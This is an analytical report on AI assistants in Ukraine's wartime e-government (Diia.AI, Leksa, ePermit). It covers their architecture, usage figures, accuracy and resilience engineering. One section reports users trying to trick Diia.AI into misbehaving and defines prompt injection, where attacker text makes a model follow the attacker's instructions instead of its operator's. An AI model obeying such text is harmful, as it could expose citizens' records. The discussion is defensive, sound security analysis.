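# Keeping AI-run state services trustworthy in wartime: evidence from Ukraine

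## State services in wartime Ukraine and where AI enters them

Ukraine runs much of its public administration online, and has continued to during a full-scale war in which Russia attacks its networks, official databases, power supply and public information. Since September 2025, part of that work has gone through an AI assistant. In this kind of AI-mediated state service, a citizen types a request in ordinary language, and a language model interprets it and either answers it or starts the official procedure. Whether people can trust such a service in wartime depends on much more than the AI, because the model relies on older state systems that Russia was attacking before the assistant existed.

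### Diia, the registers and the counters

Diia ("action" in Ukrainian) is the state's web portal and mobile app for official documents and services. Apolitical, an online network for public servants, says the project began in 2019 and offers 33 digital documents, more than 65 services in the app and more than 150 on the portal. In the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (2025), Dmytro Ovcharenko, technical director of the ministry's AI centre, says that 20 core services account for 70% of requests. Identifying those 20 would help a state that cannot keep every service running decide which to prioritise.

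The latest figure for the Diia app is 24.8 million users, announced by the digital minister, Oksana Ferchuk, in November 2026 and reported in UNITED24 Media's *Kyiv Beats Berlin and Paris as Ukraine Ranks Second in Europe*. A 2026 report by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation on its budget programmes, *Інформація про досягнення запланованої мети, завдань та результативних показників бюджетних програм*, gives a higher figure of 30.2 million Diia users at the end of 2025. That is roughly the app's users plus the 6 million or so people who use the website in a year, so it probably counts some people twice.

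Diia gives citizens a single point of access to state registers, which are official databases whose entries have legal force. The state treats a person as married, or as the owner of a flat, because a register has an entry to that effect. Different agencies keep the registers. The tax authority keeps the one for taxpayers, for example, and the Justice Ministry keeps those for property and civil status.

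The registers exchange data through a system called Trembita. Its builder, the Estonian company Cybernetica, counts 181 connected registers, more than 270 participating institutions and over 23 billion exchanges since launch. The system is decentralised, so institutions keep their own data and answer one another's queries without a central store. According to Cybernetica's *Trembita catalysing Ukraine's journey to digital government leadership*, this design helped in 2022, when some registers moved temporarily to other data centres and reconnected automatically. That advantage is plausible, but Cybernetica sells the technology and publishes no outage record alongside its account, so its further claim that government operations continued "uninterrupted" warrants caution.

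People can also apply in person at staffed administrative service centres, where a clerk handles the case. By the end of 2025, 850 centres had joined the ministry's online monitoring of service quality. The national total is probably higher, since the ministry's earlier figures show that not every centre had joined. Many people still need these centres. In a Kyiv International Institute of Sociology survey reported by the UN's development agency (UNDP, 2026), 59% of respondents had used a state e-service in 2025 and 38% had used none.

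A counter is also a fallback when the main channel for a service fails, but how well it works depends on the systems the clerk uses. decentralization.ua's *Outcomes of the work over Trembita* describes how linking Trembita to Vulyk, the centres' case-handling software, gives clerks access to state registers. This is convenient on a normal day, but when a register is unreachable, a clerk with a working computer may be able to do little more than take down an application.

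### Models, agents and official acts

A language model is a program that writes answers by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of text. In *Diia.AI*, an article he wrote as digital minister when the assistant launched, Mykhailo Fedorov explains that the assistant composes each reply afresh instead of retrieving a prepared one. Two people who ask an identical question may therefore get different replies. Fedorov presents this as flexibility, and it does help when explaining a procedure in simpler words. It is also a problem in a government office, because two citizens in the same position should get the same answer.

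An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that its output can trigger actions. The model produces a short structured text that names a service and fills in the required details, and an ordinary program then runs that service. Diia connects its model to services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard format for linking models to software. According to Digital State UA's *Diia.AI*, the protocol specifies which services are available, which parameters each one needs and what result it should return.

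Answering a question differs from carrying out an official act mostly in the effect of a mistake. If the assistant misstates the rules for a housing grant, the user may lose money by believing it, but her legal position doesn't change. An official act produces a document that banks and courts will accept, or it changes a register. Official acts also differ in whether they only read a register or add to it. An income certificate only reports what a register already contains. Registering someone as a sole trader, another use Digital State UA gives for the assistant's software link, adds an entry that creates tax obligations, and cancelling it takes a further official act.

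### One request, from phone to register

Suppose a woman in Dnipro needs proof of income for a loan. She opens the Diia portal in her phone's browser because Diia's AI assistant issues income certificates there. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) lists only residence certificates and traffic fines for the assistant's launch in the app that May. On the portal, she logs in, consents to using the assistant and types her request for the certificate. These steps require a charged phone, a working mobile mast or Wi-Fi connection, and a portal that loads.

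Her sentence first goes to the gateway, which is software between the citizen and the model. The gateway hides personal data, limits what the model can reach and filters out suspicious queries. Digital State UA says that the system also removes names, addresses and document numbers completely. Oleksandr Borniakov, then acting digital minister, gave a slightly different account in dev.ua's *People just sat there and attacked us*, saying that the gateway encodes personal data, passes the coded version to the model and decodes the reply. Whoever holds the key can turn coded data back into names, which would not be possible if the names had been removed completely.

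The model receives, in essence, "the user wants an income certificate". The model, Google's Gemini, runs partly on Google's cloud. It matches the request to a service and sends back the call for that service. Inside Diia, the platform under the portal starts the service and requests the woman's records. The query probably travels over Trembita, since Cybernetica says no new government service launches without it.

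The data comes from the State Register of Individual Taxpayers, which stores each person's accrued income and the taxes paid on it, according to *Довідка про доходи*, a leaflet for taxpayers from the State Tax Service of Ukraine. The Tax Service returns the data under its qualified electronic seal, a cryptographic mark that lets a bank check who issued the data and whether anyone has altered it. Diia generates the document, places it in the woman's account and emails it to her.

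The income figure never passes through the model. If the system works as its builders describe, the model can misinterpret her request and choose the wrong service or period, but it cannot make up an income figure.

None of this strictly requires AI. Diia offered the certificate through an ordinary online form before the assistant existed, and the State Tax Service of Ukraine's *More than 380 thousand citizens received income certificates through the Diia* (2025) counts 381,500 applicants between January and mid-April 2025. The Tax Service also has its own website for taxpayers, the e-cabinet. The woman can also apply on paper, by handing in form 10DR and showing her passport at one of the 18 tax offices listed in the State Tax Service of Ukraine's *Видача відомостей з Державного реєстру фізичних осіб* (2025), an information card for the Dnipropetrovsk region. The certificate is free and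 takes three working days. She may post the form if a notary certifies her signature, but she or a representative must still collect the certificate in person.

The request through the assistant depends on seven technical layers, with staff as an eighth. The last column below is inferred from the routes described above, assuming that only one layer fails at a time.

| Layer | What it does for the certificate | Routes left if it fails |
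|---|---|---|
| Power | Runs the phone, mast, data centre and office | Whatever has batteries or a generator |
| Network | Carries the request to Diia and on to the model | Tax office, if it can still reach the register |
| App or portal | Identifies the user, shows the chat, delivers the document | E-cabinet, tax office |
| Gateway | Filters the query and hides personal data | Ordinary Diia form, e-cabinet, tax office |
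| Model | Turns a sentence into a choice of service | Ordinary Diia form, e-cabinet, tax office |
| Data exchange | Carries the query to the register and the data back | Possibly the e-cabinet and tax office, which belong to the register's own agency |
| Register | Holds the income and tax records | None |
| Staff | Take paper applications, correct records, repair systems | Online routes, until something needs a human decision |

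The AI is the most dispensable part of this service. If Google's cloud became unreachable, the woman would fill in a form instead. Every route depends on the register, and adding a better chatbot or another counter would not remove that dependence.

Users may not always have a form to fall back on when the AI layer fails. Fedorov wrote that Diia.AI should ultimately become the single access point for all services on the portal, and Ovcharenko has said that chat-only services may follow. A chat-only service would stop working whenever the model or the gateway did. A ministry can avoid this by keeping the old forms running, but someone would have to decide to pay for them after most users have moved to the chat.

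### Four ways to fail

The table covers only layers that stop working, but a layer can also do harm while it keeps running. In this report, a wartime state service is trustworthy if it avoids four failures: being unavailable, being wrong, being read or controlled by others, and being impersonated.

Unavailability is the easiest problem to notice. 112.ua's *Birth, marriage, divorce, and name change records restored on 'Diia'* reports that Diia users lost access to these records after a Russian cyberattack on the Justice Ministry, until the ministry restored its systems. Fedorov advised people to keep their paper documents.

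A wrong answer may go unnoticed for months. For example, a person whose house was damaged by a missile might ask about compensation, be wrongly told that she does not qualify, and never apply. Language models sometimes produce fluent false statements, called hallucinations. Fwdays' *Houston, We Have a Hallucination*, the announcement of a conference talk on building Diia.AI, lists unpredictable hallucinations among the difficulties the developers met. Even an assistant whose model works correctly will issue wrong certificates with valid seals if it reads a corrupted register.

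The risk that outsiders could read Diia.AI's data or control the service shaped it from the start. According to dev.ua, European partners and security specialists most feared that Ukrainians' personal data would enter a large language model and stay there, and Borniakov said the ministry could not have launched without the gateway. An intruder who can alter a register has some control over the service, and so does a foreign company that can withdraw the model, even if it never sees personal data.

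A fraudster can impersonate a state service without access to any state system. In 2025, for example, Diia handled applications for a winter support payment of 1,000 hryvnias. A fraudster could have copied the application page, added a chat window and asked applicants for their bank card details. Such a window would look less odd as people grow used to dealing with the state by chat.

These four aims conflict with each other. A ministry that shuts down a register to keep an intruder out keeps control of the service but makes it unavailable. Copying the data to servers abroad protects it from missiles but puts it within reach of another country's courts. Asking whether a service is trustworthy therefore makes little sense without saying which failure its operators are prepared to risk and for how long.

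Russia has attacked Ukraine's civilian digital systems with both cyberattacks and physical strikes. In January 2022, weeks before the full-scale invasion, attackers defaced dozens of Ukrainian government websites. On 24 February, as the invasion began, they disabled modems on the satellite network of the American company Viasat. Later cyberattacks knocked out Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, in December 2023, hit the Justice Ministry's registers in December 2024, and took down the state railway's online ticketing in March 2025. UNITED24 Media reports that Russian strikes on 23 September 2026 damaged data centres and communication networks, disrupting the internet for around 100,000 households in Kyiv and the surrounding regions.

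This report presents the evidence by type, starting with records of the assistants now in use, then engineering theory, counts of attacks, accounts of particular attacks, the ownership of data and models, experiments and audits, and public surveys. Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, and the main comparison is with the 2026 strikes on data centres in the Gulf.

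## What Ukraine's AI assistants do and what is known of their performance

### What Diia.AI can do

Besides the income certificate on the portal, Diia.AI issues residence certificates for adults and children in the app, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine. It also notifies app users of traffic fines and gives them a payment link. For most other services, it only gives advice. In *Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development* (2025), the ministry said Diia.AI could advise on over 200 services, but in *A global case study from Google* (2026) it gave the number as more than 150. The lower figure probably covers only the portal.

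An earlier technical choice made it possible to tell the model which details each service needs. Kitsoft's *Diia.AI Now Supports Voice Conversations* explains that the company built the assistant on a low-code platform, where developers assemble standard blocks instead of writing all the code themselves. In GovInsider's *Ukrainian residents can now speak to its government portal Diia.AI*, Kitsoft's chief executive, Oleksandr Iefremov, says that storing every service in the same way makes clear which inputs it needs. The developers' conference talk announced by Fwdays lists old and complex registries among their problems, and Kitsoft expects the assistant to gain new services only as the state connects more registries.

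Diia.AI can also look up users' business registration, tax group, property, land, pension and insurance records, according to Kitsoft. Protecting privacy is harder here than with the income certificate, which Diia generates without showing the model the income figure, because a chat reply about someone's flat has to contain details of the flat. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine says that the model works only from anonymised information, so Diia presumably puts the personal details back afterwards, as Borniakov's account of coding and decoding implies. The ministry gives no test results for this design. Software can find names and document numbers fairly easily because they follow patterns, but it will have more trouble detecting that a widow has identified herself by describing the missile strike that killed her husband.

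In July 2026 the ministry added voice to the portal's assistant, using technology from the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. *Just say your request* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2026) presents this as help for people who have difficulty typing or reading from a screen. Voice also creates another route for personal data, through the speech software. That software has to turn speech into text before a text filter can remove a name, and if the assistant reads an insurance record aloud, the software must receive the record in readable form. The announcement does not state where this processing happens.

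Users must consent to the assistant, confirm voice mode in the settings before it starts, and pay fines themselves through a link. The published accounts mention no further check for documents. In RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026), a user writes "Give me an income certificate" and the document arrives. In Lviv IT Cluster's account (2025), the assistant creates an application if one is needed, then notifies the user of the result. There may be a confirmation screen that neither account mentions.

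An unwanted income certificate does little harm, because it changes no register and goes to the user's own account. But in a panel discussion reported by dev.ua, Borniakov said that the ministry was planning to let users register a car or a home address by speaking. A misheard street name could then become an official entry. Before such a service goes live, Diia should have a confirmation step that shows users exactly what will change and waits for their approval. An ordinary program should run this step so that the model cannot skip it.

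It is unclear which version of Gemini is now in use. The ministry last named an exact version, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in October 2025. In March 2026 it wrote only "Gemini Flash", and in May, when it announced the app, only "Gemini". The version matters because a new model can change the answers about every service at once, and test results from the old model may not apply to the new one.

### From portal to app, and the conflicting figures

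Accounts differ on when in September 2025 the portal's assistant started. dev.ua's *Over 35,000 Ukrainians have already used "Diia.AI"* gives 1 September, but on 9 October the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine wrote that people had been using it for "more than three weeks", which suggests a mid-September start.

Demand exceeded the ministry's forecast. Ovcharenko had expected 150,000 requests a month, but by October he expected 300,000. He was more worried about the app because it had over 22 million users, far more than the portal. He thought the load would be enormous if even a quarter of them used the assistant.

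The ministry launched the app version on 14 May 2026 as an open beta, which anyone could use while developers were still working on it. In *What every government can learn from Ukraine's AI-powered public services*, Valeriia Koval, a deputy digital minister, writes that 100,000 people tried Diia.AI in its first 24 hours and more than a million within a week. She must mean the app version, since the portal's assistant had only 20,000 users in its first two weeks. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* gives a later ministry figure of 3 million users of the app version in the first month, which is about one in eight of the people who have the app and half the share that worried Ovcharenko.

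The table sets these figures beside the others that officials have given. One early count, of 35,000 users and 1,000 documents, also appears in Digital State UA's *World's first national AI assistant?*

| Period | Channel | People | Messages or requests | Documents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two weeks | Portal | 20,000 | 64,000 | Not given | Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine |
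| Autumn 2025 | Portal | 35,000 | Not given | 1,000 | Digital State UA |
| Launch to March 2026 | Portal | 200,000 | Not given | 6,000 | RBC-Ukraine |
| Launch to May 2026 | Portal | Not given | 6 million | 350,000 | dev.ua |
| Launch to June 2026 | Portal | 350,000 | 2 million | Not given | EconoTimes |
| First month of the app | App | 3 million | Not given | Not given | EconoTimes |

The May figures, which dev.ua took from a talk by Borniakov, don't fit the other figures. If they were right, the assistant would have issued 6,000 certificates in its first six months and about 344,000 in the next two. The running total of messages would also have fallen from 6 million in May to 2 million in June.

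Most likely the 350,000 in May were people, and either Borniakov or the reporter mistakenly called them certificates. Earlier counts support this, since there were about 3 certificates for every 100 users in both autumn 2025 and March 2026. At that rate, 350,000 users would have received roughly 10,000 certificates. The 6 million is harder to explain, but it may include queries that the filters blocked, or count several technical requests for each message a user typed. Until the ministry explains it, the June figures of 350,000 people and 2 million messages are the better ones to use for the portal.

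Ten thousand certificates is a small number for this service. Based on the State Tax Service's count, applicants through Diia averaged about 3,600 a day in early 2025, before the assistant existed, compared with about 33 a day through the chat up to March 2026. Early 2025 may have been unusually busy, but the chat probably still handled at most a few per cent of requests. It had handled a quarter on the day of its release, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, presumably because people were curious.

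The published totals don't show why the other 97% of users didn't get a certificate, so the low share of certificates doesn't mean the assistant failed them. Many will have wanted advice, and others were just trying it out. Some may have wanted a certificate, failed to get one and gone back to the form.

### Users who tried to break it

At DOU Day, a Ukrainian technology conference, Borniakov said that "a very large part" of the requests from people trying out the assistant were attempts to get it to do things it shouldn't. dev.ua reported this as "the lion's share", which is stronger than what he said. He gave no count, and his examples, such as "Give me this" and "Tell me about that", could have come from confused users as well as hostile or mischievous ones.

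The developers responded by adding what Borniakov called a "hard rail", and he said the wave of attempts had since subsided. He didn't describe how the rail works, but the name suggests a fixed rule outside the model. Such a rule would be useful against prompt injection, because text that may persuade a model to ignore its instructions won't make an ordinary program ignore a rule. In prompt injection, an attacker writes text to make the model follow his instructions instead of its operator's.

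Withstanding many attempts to trick it is only limited evidence that the assistant is secure, because Borniakov didn't say how many attempts succeeded or what the successful ones achieved. Getting a chatbot to write a rude poem embarrasses the ministry, but getting it to fetch a stranger's property records would be a serious breach. If Diia checks each user's identity and permissions outside the model, a user who tricks the model should still reach only her own records. These checks would matter more than the number of failed attempts, since few of the people trying will have had the patience or skill of a Russian intelligence service.

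### Assistants that only advise

The Justice Ministry chose a narrower design for Leksa, the assistant it launched on its website in November 2026. According to Компьютерное Обозрение's *AI-асистентка Мін'юсту надає інформацію про 176 державних послуг*, Leksa covers 176 of the ministry's services, from registering a birth to settling an inheritance. Users describe what they need and get step-by-step instructions, a list of documents and links to the official forms and registers.

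Leksa answers only from laws and service descriptions that the ministry's staff have checked. It has no access to outside sources and doesn't ask for personal data or analyse anyone's legal situation. The ministry says people shouldn't base legally significant decisions on its answers, but that advice is hard to follow for someone who has just used Leksa to find out which documents she needs to claim an inheritance.

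These limits make Leksa much safer than an assistant that can take actions, because an attacker who takes it over can mislead people but can't reach a register through it. The limits do less to prevent wrong answers. A model can misread a correct document or leave out an exception, and the checked documents go out of date whenever the law changes. The ministry says it will update them. It should also be able to add temporary notices quickly. Otherwise, during an attack like the one on the ministry's registers in December 2024, Leksa could keep sending people to registers that are offline.

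State agencies are also using AI to answer telephone calls. The Ministry of Economy and Environment of Ukraine (2026) reports that a voice assistant at the State Employment Service took all calls outside working hours during a pilot and now handles about 20% of routine daytime enquiries. Koval says the digital ministry is adding a voice assistant to its own hotline. These assistants extend the service to hours when no staff are on duty, but people who ring because the chat has failed may reach another AI system, which could depend on the same supplier. ElevenLabs worked on both the Employment Service's assistant and the voice on the Diia portal.

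RBC-Ukraine reports that an automated system handles more than 90% of enquiries to Diia's support desk and that staff step in only for complex cases. "Handles" could mean that the system solved the problem or that the user gave up before reaching a person. The share of users who came back with the same problem would help distinguish the two.

### An AI that recommends decisions

ePermit, the economy ministry's online service for permits and licences, uses AI on the official's side of the counter. Google DeepMind's *The Ministry of Economy, Ecology and Agriculture of Ukraine digitizes licensing process* describes how it works for veterinary licences, the first type to use it. One model, Qwen 2.5, reads the text in an applicant's scanned documents. The system adds data from state registers. A second model, Google's Gemma 3, then checks that the application is complete and consistent and that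 the applicant meets requirements such as minimum age and education. It recommends that the official issue the licence, reject the application or examine it further by hand.

Both are open-weight models, which the ministry can download and run itself. Gemma runs on the ministry's system in a Ukrainian data centre. According to Google DeepMind, Ukrainian law requires AI systems in public services to run in a closed environment, without cloud services or outside connections. Yet Diia.AI uses a cloud service. Google DeepMind may have stated the rule too broadly, or the rule may apply only to systems that handle identifiable personal data. In the second case, Diia.AI's legality would depend on its gateway.

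ePermit logs the models' inputs, outputs and rules, so an auditor could find out why it recommended a rejection. That is a real strength. The evidence that it works well is thinner. Google DeepMind writes that it has cut processing times "dramatically" and reduced rejections, resubmissions and workload, but gives no figures. It also lists an evaluation framework among the things the developers still have to build. As the supplier of the model, Google has an interest in a good result.

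The official makes the final decision, but this protects applicants only if she sometimes disagrees with the model. Reading an application can take hours, and the system is meant to save her that time. Checking each recommendation fully would use up most of the time saved, but without that check the recommendation in effect becomes the decision. To test how well this review works, the economy ministry could use its logs to count how often officials overrule a recommendation, and have a second official judge a sample of applications without seeing the model's recommendations.

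### Accuracy

None of these systems has a published error rate. The digital ministry's announcements about Diia.AI give the number of users, messages and certificates, but no uptime record, list of security incidents or count of complaints. The press has mostly repeated these announcements. Kitsoft lists a Guinness World Record for the first government AI assistant to provide services nationally, and says that the World Economic Forum chose Diia.AI as one of four case studies in a 2026 report, but neither shows that the assistant's answers are accurate.

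The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine collects feedback from users, who can press like or dislike or leave a comment after each reply. The ministry says this helps the assistant work more accurately. Ratings will reveal replies that are rude, confusing or obviously wrong, but they won't reveal errors that users believe, such as a clear, friendly but wrong explanation of why someone doesn't qualify for a payment.

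Measuring accuracy properly wouldn't be expensive. Staff who know the rules could grade a random sample of real replies, with personal details removed. If 5% of replies were wrong, a sample of 1,000 would estimate the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. Staff should grade serious mistakes separately, because a wrongly denied benefit is worse than a wrong opening hour. Even a 1% error rate would mean about 20,000 wrong replies to the 2 million messages that users had sent by June 2026.

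Britain published more about a much smaller trial. GOV.UK Chat answers questions using the government's own website. In January 2024 its developers at the Government Digital Service reported that nearly 70% of users in the trial found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But the developers also found some hallucinations, and concluded that the answers weren't accurate enough for a site where people expect the facts to be right. The trial used much weaker models than today's, so its results don't give a likely error rate for Diia.AI. They show that a government can publish unflattering results about its own assistant, and that users can like answers that experts would consider too inaccurate.

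New York City released the MyCity chatbot, an assistant for business owners, in October 2023 and promised answers drawn from the city's web pages. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, asked it legal questions whose answers they already knew. The chatbot told them that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers and that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Both are illegal in New York. The city left the chatbot online, and in early 2026 Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced plans to scrap it.

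The Markup chose its questions to find mistakes, so its results don't give an error rate. But they show that official source material isn't enough to prevent serious errors, which is directly relevant to Leksa. A few Ukrainian lawyers could test Leksa in a similar way by asking it 50 questions in an afternoon, including some where the law has recently changed, and publishing the answers.

### The argument over speed

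Ukraine's officials think moving slowly would be the greater mistake. In June 2026 Roman Kyslyi, the new head of the AI centre at the Ministry of Digital Transformation, gave an interview on why the country could not risk being cautious in the AI race. In November he said that the need to keep vital public services running during the war had sped up adoption. His predecessor, Danylo Tsvok, called speed of execution one of Ukraine's key assets in *AI agents, WIN-WIN partnerships and a homegrown LLM* (2026). Ferchuk, the minister, wants other countries to benefit too, and in Euronews' *Kyiv's digital minister* (2026) she invites Europe to use Ukraine as an "AI sandbox", a place to try things out.

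Koval argues that the urgency of war removed old bureaucracy and let the state build services that people needed, such as online marriage for soldiers at the front. She wants the state to go further and use AI to offer people help before they ask. She says Ukraine prepares companies for future requirements before it passes laws. In the meantime, companies can test products in a government programme that audits them for bias and privacy before they reach the market. She doesn't say whether Diia.AI went through such an audit.

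*Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, a review of Ukraine by the intergovernmental OECD, independently supports part of this. It warns that delay also has drawbacks, including worse services and a government that falls too far behind private companies to oversee their technology. It adds that excessive caution can hold back even low-risk uses with large benefits.

The same review makes the best-documented case for slowing down. Ukraine had no dedicated body to supervise AI, no central list of the AI systems its government uses and no legally binding standards for running high-risk ones. Public contracts had no clauses specific to AI. The OECD recommended assessing the likely impact of every public-sector AI project before it starts. Its analysis stops in June 2025, three months before Diia.AI appeared, and Ukraine was drafting an AI law at the time, so some of these gaps may have closed.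 But even after the assistant had reached the app, Koval still described legislation as a step that would come later.

*Million in a Week* (2026), published by the Ukrainian outlet RazomUA within days of the app's launch, raises a more practical doubt about whether the state can cope with a new kind of service, in which a person writes a request and gets a result. Diia.AI invites people to ask for anything but can complete only a handful of services. As users come to expect results, the ministry will be under pressure to add more services, including ones that change registers.

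The wartime argument is strong for the Employment Service's telephone assistant, which answers at night when nobody else would, but weaker for Diia.AI's certificates. The income certificate already had an online form, and the ministry advertised the residence certificates by saying that users no longer had to look for them in the menu. The assistant makes these services easier to find, which is useful, but they would have kept running without it.

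Releasing services quickly is also easier to defend when mistakes are easy to undo. The ministry can reissue a certificate in minutes, but correcting a wrong entry in a property register may take a court case. The ministry could therefore keep releasing advice and read-only documents quickly, as long as it measured their errors, and hold back services that change registers until it had published the results. This would delay the car and address registrations that Borniakov has announced, but not the documents the assistant already issues.

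Proactive services will need particular care. Ferchuk plans to launch the first by the end of 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine. Diia would suggest programmes and payments a person is entitled to, based on information already in registers, such as student status or membership of a group with special benefits. The EU's AI Act, which Ukraine intends to follow in its own law, treats systems that assess eligibility for benefits as high-risk. Suggesting a payment is less serious than deciding who gets one, and people could presumably still apply without a suggestion. But someone the system overlooks would receive no message that she could rate or complain about.

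## What resilience engineering says about continuity

Without published uptime records, outsiders can't tell how often Ukraine's AI assistants fail or how long they stay down. Engineering theory can partly make up for this by showing how the layers under a service combine and which backups are likely to help when one fails. Much of that theory comes from resilience engineering, the study of how hospitals, space missions, internet companies and other organisations keep working during disruptions.

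### What a resilient organisation can do

In *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?* (2010), Erik Hollnagel, a founder of the field, defines resilience as the ability to adjust before, during or after a disturbance so that required operations continue. His definition in *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* also covers continuous stress, so it suits a long war better than a definition built around single accidents.

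Hollnagel divides resilience into four abilities: responding to what is happening now, monitoring what could soon become a problem, anticipating developments further ahead, and learning from what has already happened. For Diia, responding might mean having someone on duty at night who can disconnect the model and knows she is allowed to. A count of outages comes too late to prevent them, so monitoring needs earlier signs, such as the hours of generator fuel left at a data centre and the date when staff last restored a register from its backup. Anticipating includes asking what would happen if Google withdrew its model. Hollnagel writes that learning is hard when disasters are rare, because people need frequent and fairly similar events to learn from, and Ukraine has had many of these.

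Hollnagel rates each ability on a scale from "excellent" to "missing" and doesn't combine the ratings into a single score. He also doesn't prescribe a balance between the abilities. A fire brigade, for example, needs to be better at responding than at long-range planning. The ratings can reveal neglected abilities, but they depend on honest judges, and a ministry has reasons to rate itself generously.

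Continuity protects people from losing access to a service but does little to protect them from one that leaks their data. Diia could deliver every certificate on time while an intruder copied the records behind them. His argument that a resilient organisation must also be safe, because the same thing can't go right and wrong at once, therefore doesn't hold for state services.

David Woods (2015), an engineer at Ohio State University, also sorted the meanings of "resilience" into four. Eisenberg's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* explains them in plain terms for military planners. A robust system keeps working as intended, for example when a generator powers a data centre during a power cut. Rebound is a return to normal after a disruption, such as restoring a register from a backup. Graceful extensibility is the ability to extend what a system can do when events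 go beyond what anyone planned for. Clerks would show this if they set up a paper queue within an hour of unexpectedly losing a system. Sustained adaptability means keeping that ability for years as threats and technology change.

Spending on one of these may do nothing for the others. A bigger generator makes a data centre more robust against power cuts, but it won't bring back deleted records or help clerks improvise.

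Woods is most concerned with brittleness, the sudden collapse of a system that events have pushed past its limits. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), he describes three ways this happens. An organisation may run out of capacity because problems arrive faster than it can deal with them, as a repair team would if a second attack came while it was still fixing the damage from the first. Its parts may work against each other, for example if security staff take a register offline while service centres keep booking appointments that need it. Or it may stick to an approach that has stopped working.

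In *Resilience is a Verb* (2018), Woods argues that organisations that optimise for normal conditions perform better on average but suffer a larger share of big collapses. Such collapses would be more common if staff didn't constantly adapt to fill gaps in plans. Because staff do this work well, managers may not notice it and may cut the spare time and people it depends on. A ministry that closed quiet counters because most visitors had moved to the app could be making this mistake.

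Woods wants organisations to give front-line staff more initiative and put less pressure on them to follow rules. This advice is harder to apply in a registry office than in a hospital, where a nurse may save a patient by improvising, because a clerk who improvises may issue a document that a court later declares void. A state can reduce that risk by deciding in advance which rules staff may relax in an emergency, who can authorise it and how long the resulting documents stay valid.

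Hollnagel and Woods write mostly about accidents, faults and overload. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), published as SP 800-160 volume 2 by the US standards agency NIST, also covers deliberate attack. Its four goals for an organisation are to anticipate attacks and other adversity, withstand them by continuing its essential functions, recover the functions it loses, and adapt as threats and technology change.

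These resemble Hollnagel's abilities, but the guide starts from the harsher assumption that attackers will get past the defences and stay inside for a long time. A ministry following it would plan to keep serving people while an intruder, perhaps undetected, is in its network.

To withstand an attack, the ministry also has to know which functions are essential. Diia's 20 core services are the most requested, but how often people request a service is a poor measure of how urgently they need it. For example, few people register a death on any given day, but those who do can't easily wait a month.

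### Measuring an interruption

Engineers describe an interruption by its recovery time, which is how long it takes to restore the service, and its recovery point, which is the moment of the last usable copy of the data. The recovery point determines how much work is lost or has to be entered again. Suppose staff back up a register at midnight, and at 6 p.m. a wiper, a program that destroys data, erases the register. Even if staff restore the backup within an hour, they lose 18 hours of entries.

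More frequent backups reduce that loss only if the copies are sound. If an intruder has spent a month altering entries, the recent backups will contain the altered entries too. The ministry would then have to return to a copy from before the break-in or check a month of entries by hand. For Ross and colleagues, a key challenge is deciding how far to trust data and functions as they are restored.

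Neither number describes a partial outage well. For that, engineers plot the level of service over time. The line starts at 100%, drops when the attack succeeds and climbs as staff restore the system. The area between the line and 100% is the amount of service lost:

Lost service = ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt

Q(t) is the share of normal service available at time t. Suppose one ministry delivers nothing for 2 days and then runs at half capacity for 10. It takes 12 days to recover fully and loses 2 + 5 = 7 days' worth of service. A second ministry delivers nothing for 7 days and then returns to normal at once. It recovers 5 days sooner but loses the same amount of service.

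Most citizens would be better off with the first ministry, which can handle urgent cases first from the third day. The lost area therefore measures harm only roughly, unless the ministry gives more weight to the most essential services. The measure should also count only correct service. Otherwise, an assistant that kept issuing certificates from a corrupted register would score 100% throughout the attack.

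### Chains, backups and common causes

Availability is the share of time that something works. When a service needs several layers at once and they fail independently, its availability is the product of the layers' availabilities. For illustration, these could be 0.995 for power, 0.99 for the network, 0.998 for the portal, 0.995 for the model and 0.995 for the register. These figures don't come from measurements of Diia.

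0.995 × 0.99 × 0.998 × 0.995 × 0.995 ≈ 0.973

Each layer looks reliable, but together they leave the service down for 2.7% of the year, or about 9.8 days. That total could be 38 minutes every night, which few people would notice, or a single outage of nearly ten days.

A fallback that works only 95% of the time, such as a counter, would cut the time people have no channel at all from 9.8 days a year to about 12 hours, if its failures are independent of the main service's.

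This result depends heavily on independence. A common-cause failure is a single event that disables both the main system and its backup. If U is the main service's downtime, c the share of it caused by such events and f the fallback's availability the rest of the time, then:

Time without any channel = U × (c + (1 − c) × (1 − f))

If 30% of the downtime is shared, people have no channel for about 3.3 days a year, nearly seven times as long as with an independent fallback. The table shows a few variations.

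| Arrangement | Time without any channel in a year |
|---|---|
| AI assistant alone | 9.8 days |
| Assistant, plus an ordinary form on the same portal | 8.0 days |
| Assistant, plus an independent fallback that works 95% of the time | 12 hours |
| The same fallback, with 30% of downtime shared | 3.3 days |
| A better fallback that works 99% of the time, with 30% shared | 3.0 days |
| The 95% fallback, with 15% shared | 1.9 days |

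Raising the fallback's availability from 95% to 99% prevents about 7 hours of downtime a year, while halving the share of outages that affect both channels prevents about 33. A ministry with a limited budget should therefore find out what its channels share before improving any one of them. The ordinary form prevents less than two days of downtime because it relies on all the same layers as the assistant except the model.

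It is plausible that 30% of the downtime would be shared. In this example the register is down for 0.5% of the year, which is nearly a fifth of the total downtime, and a counter that can't work without the register is down for all of that time too. Power and network failures could add to the shared downtime. Shared dependencies can also be hard to see from outside. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world. Two chatbots from different suppliers would be poor backups for each other if both relied on such a company.

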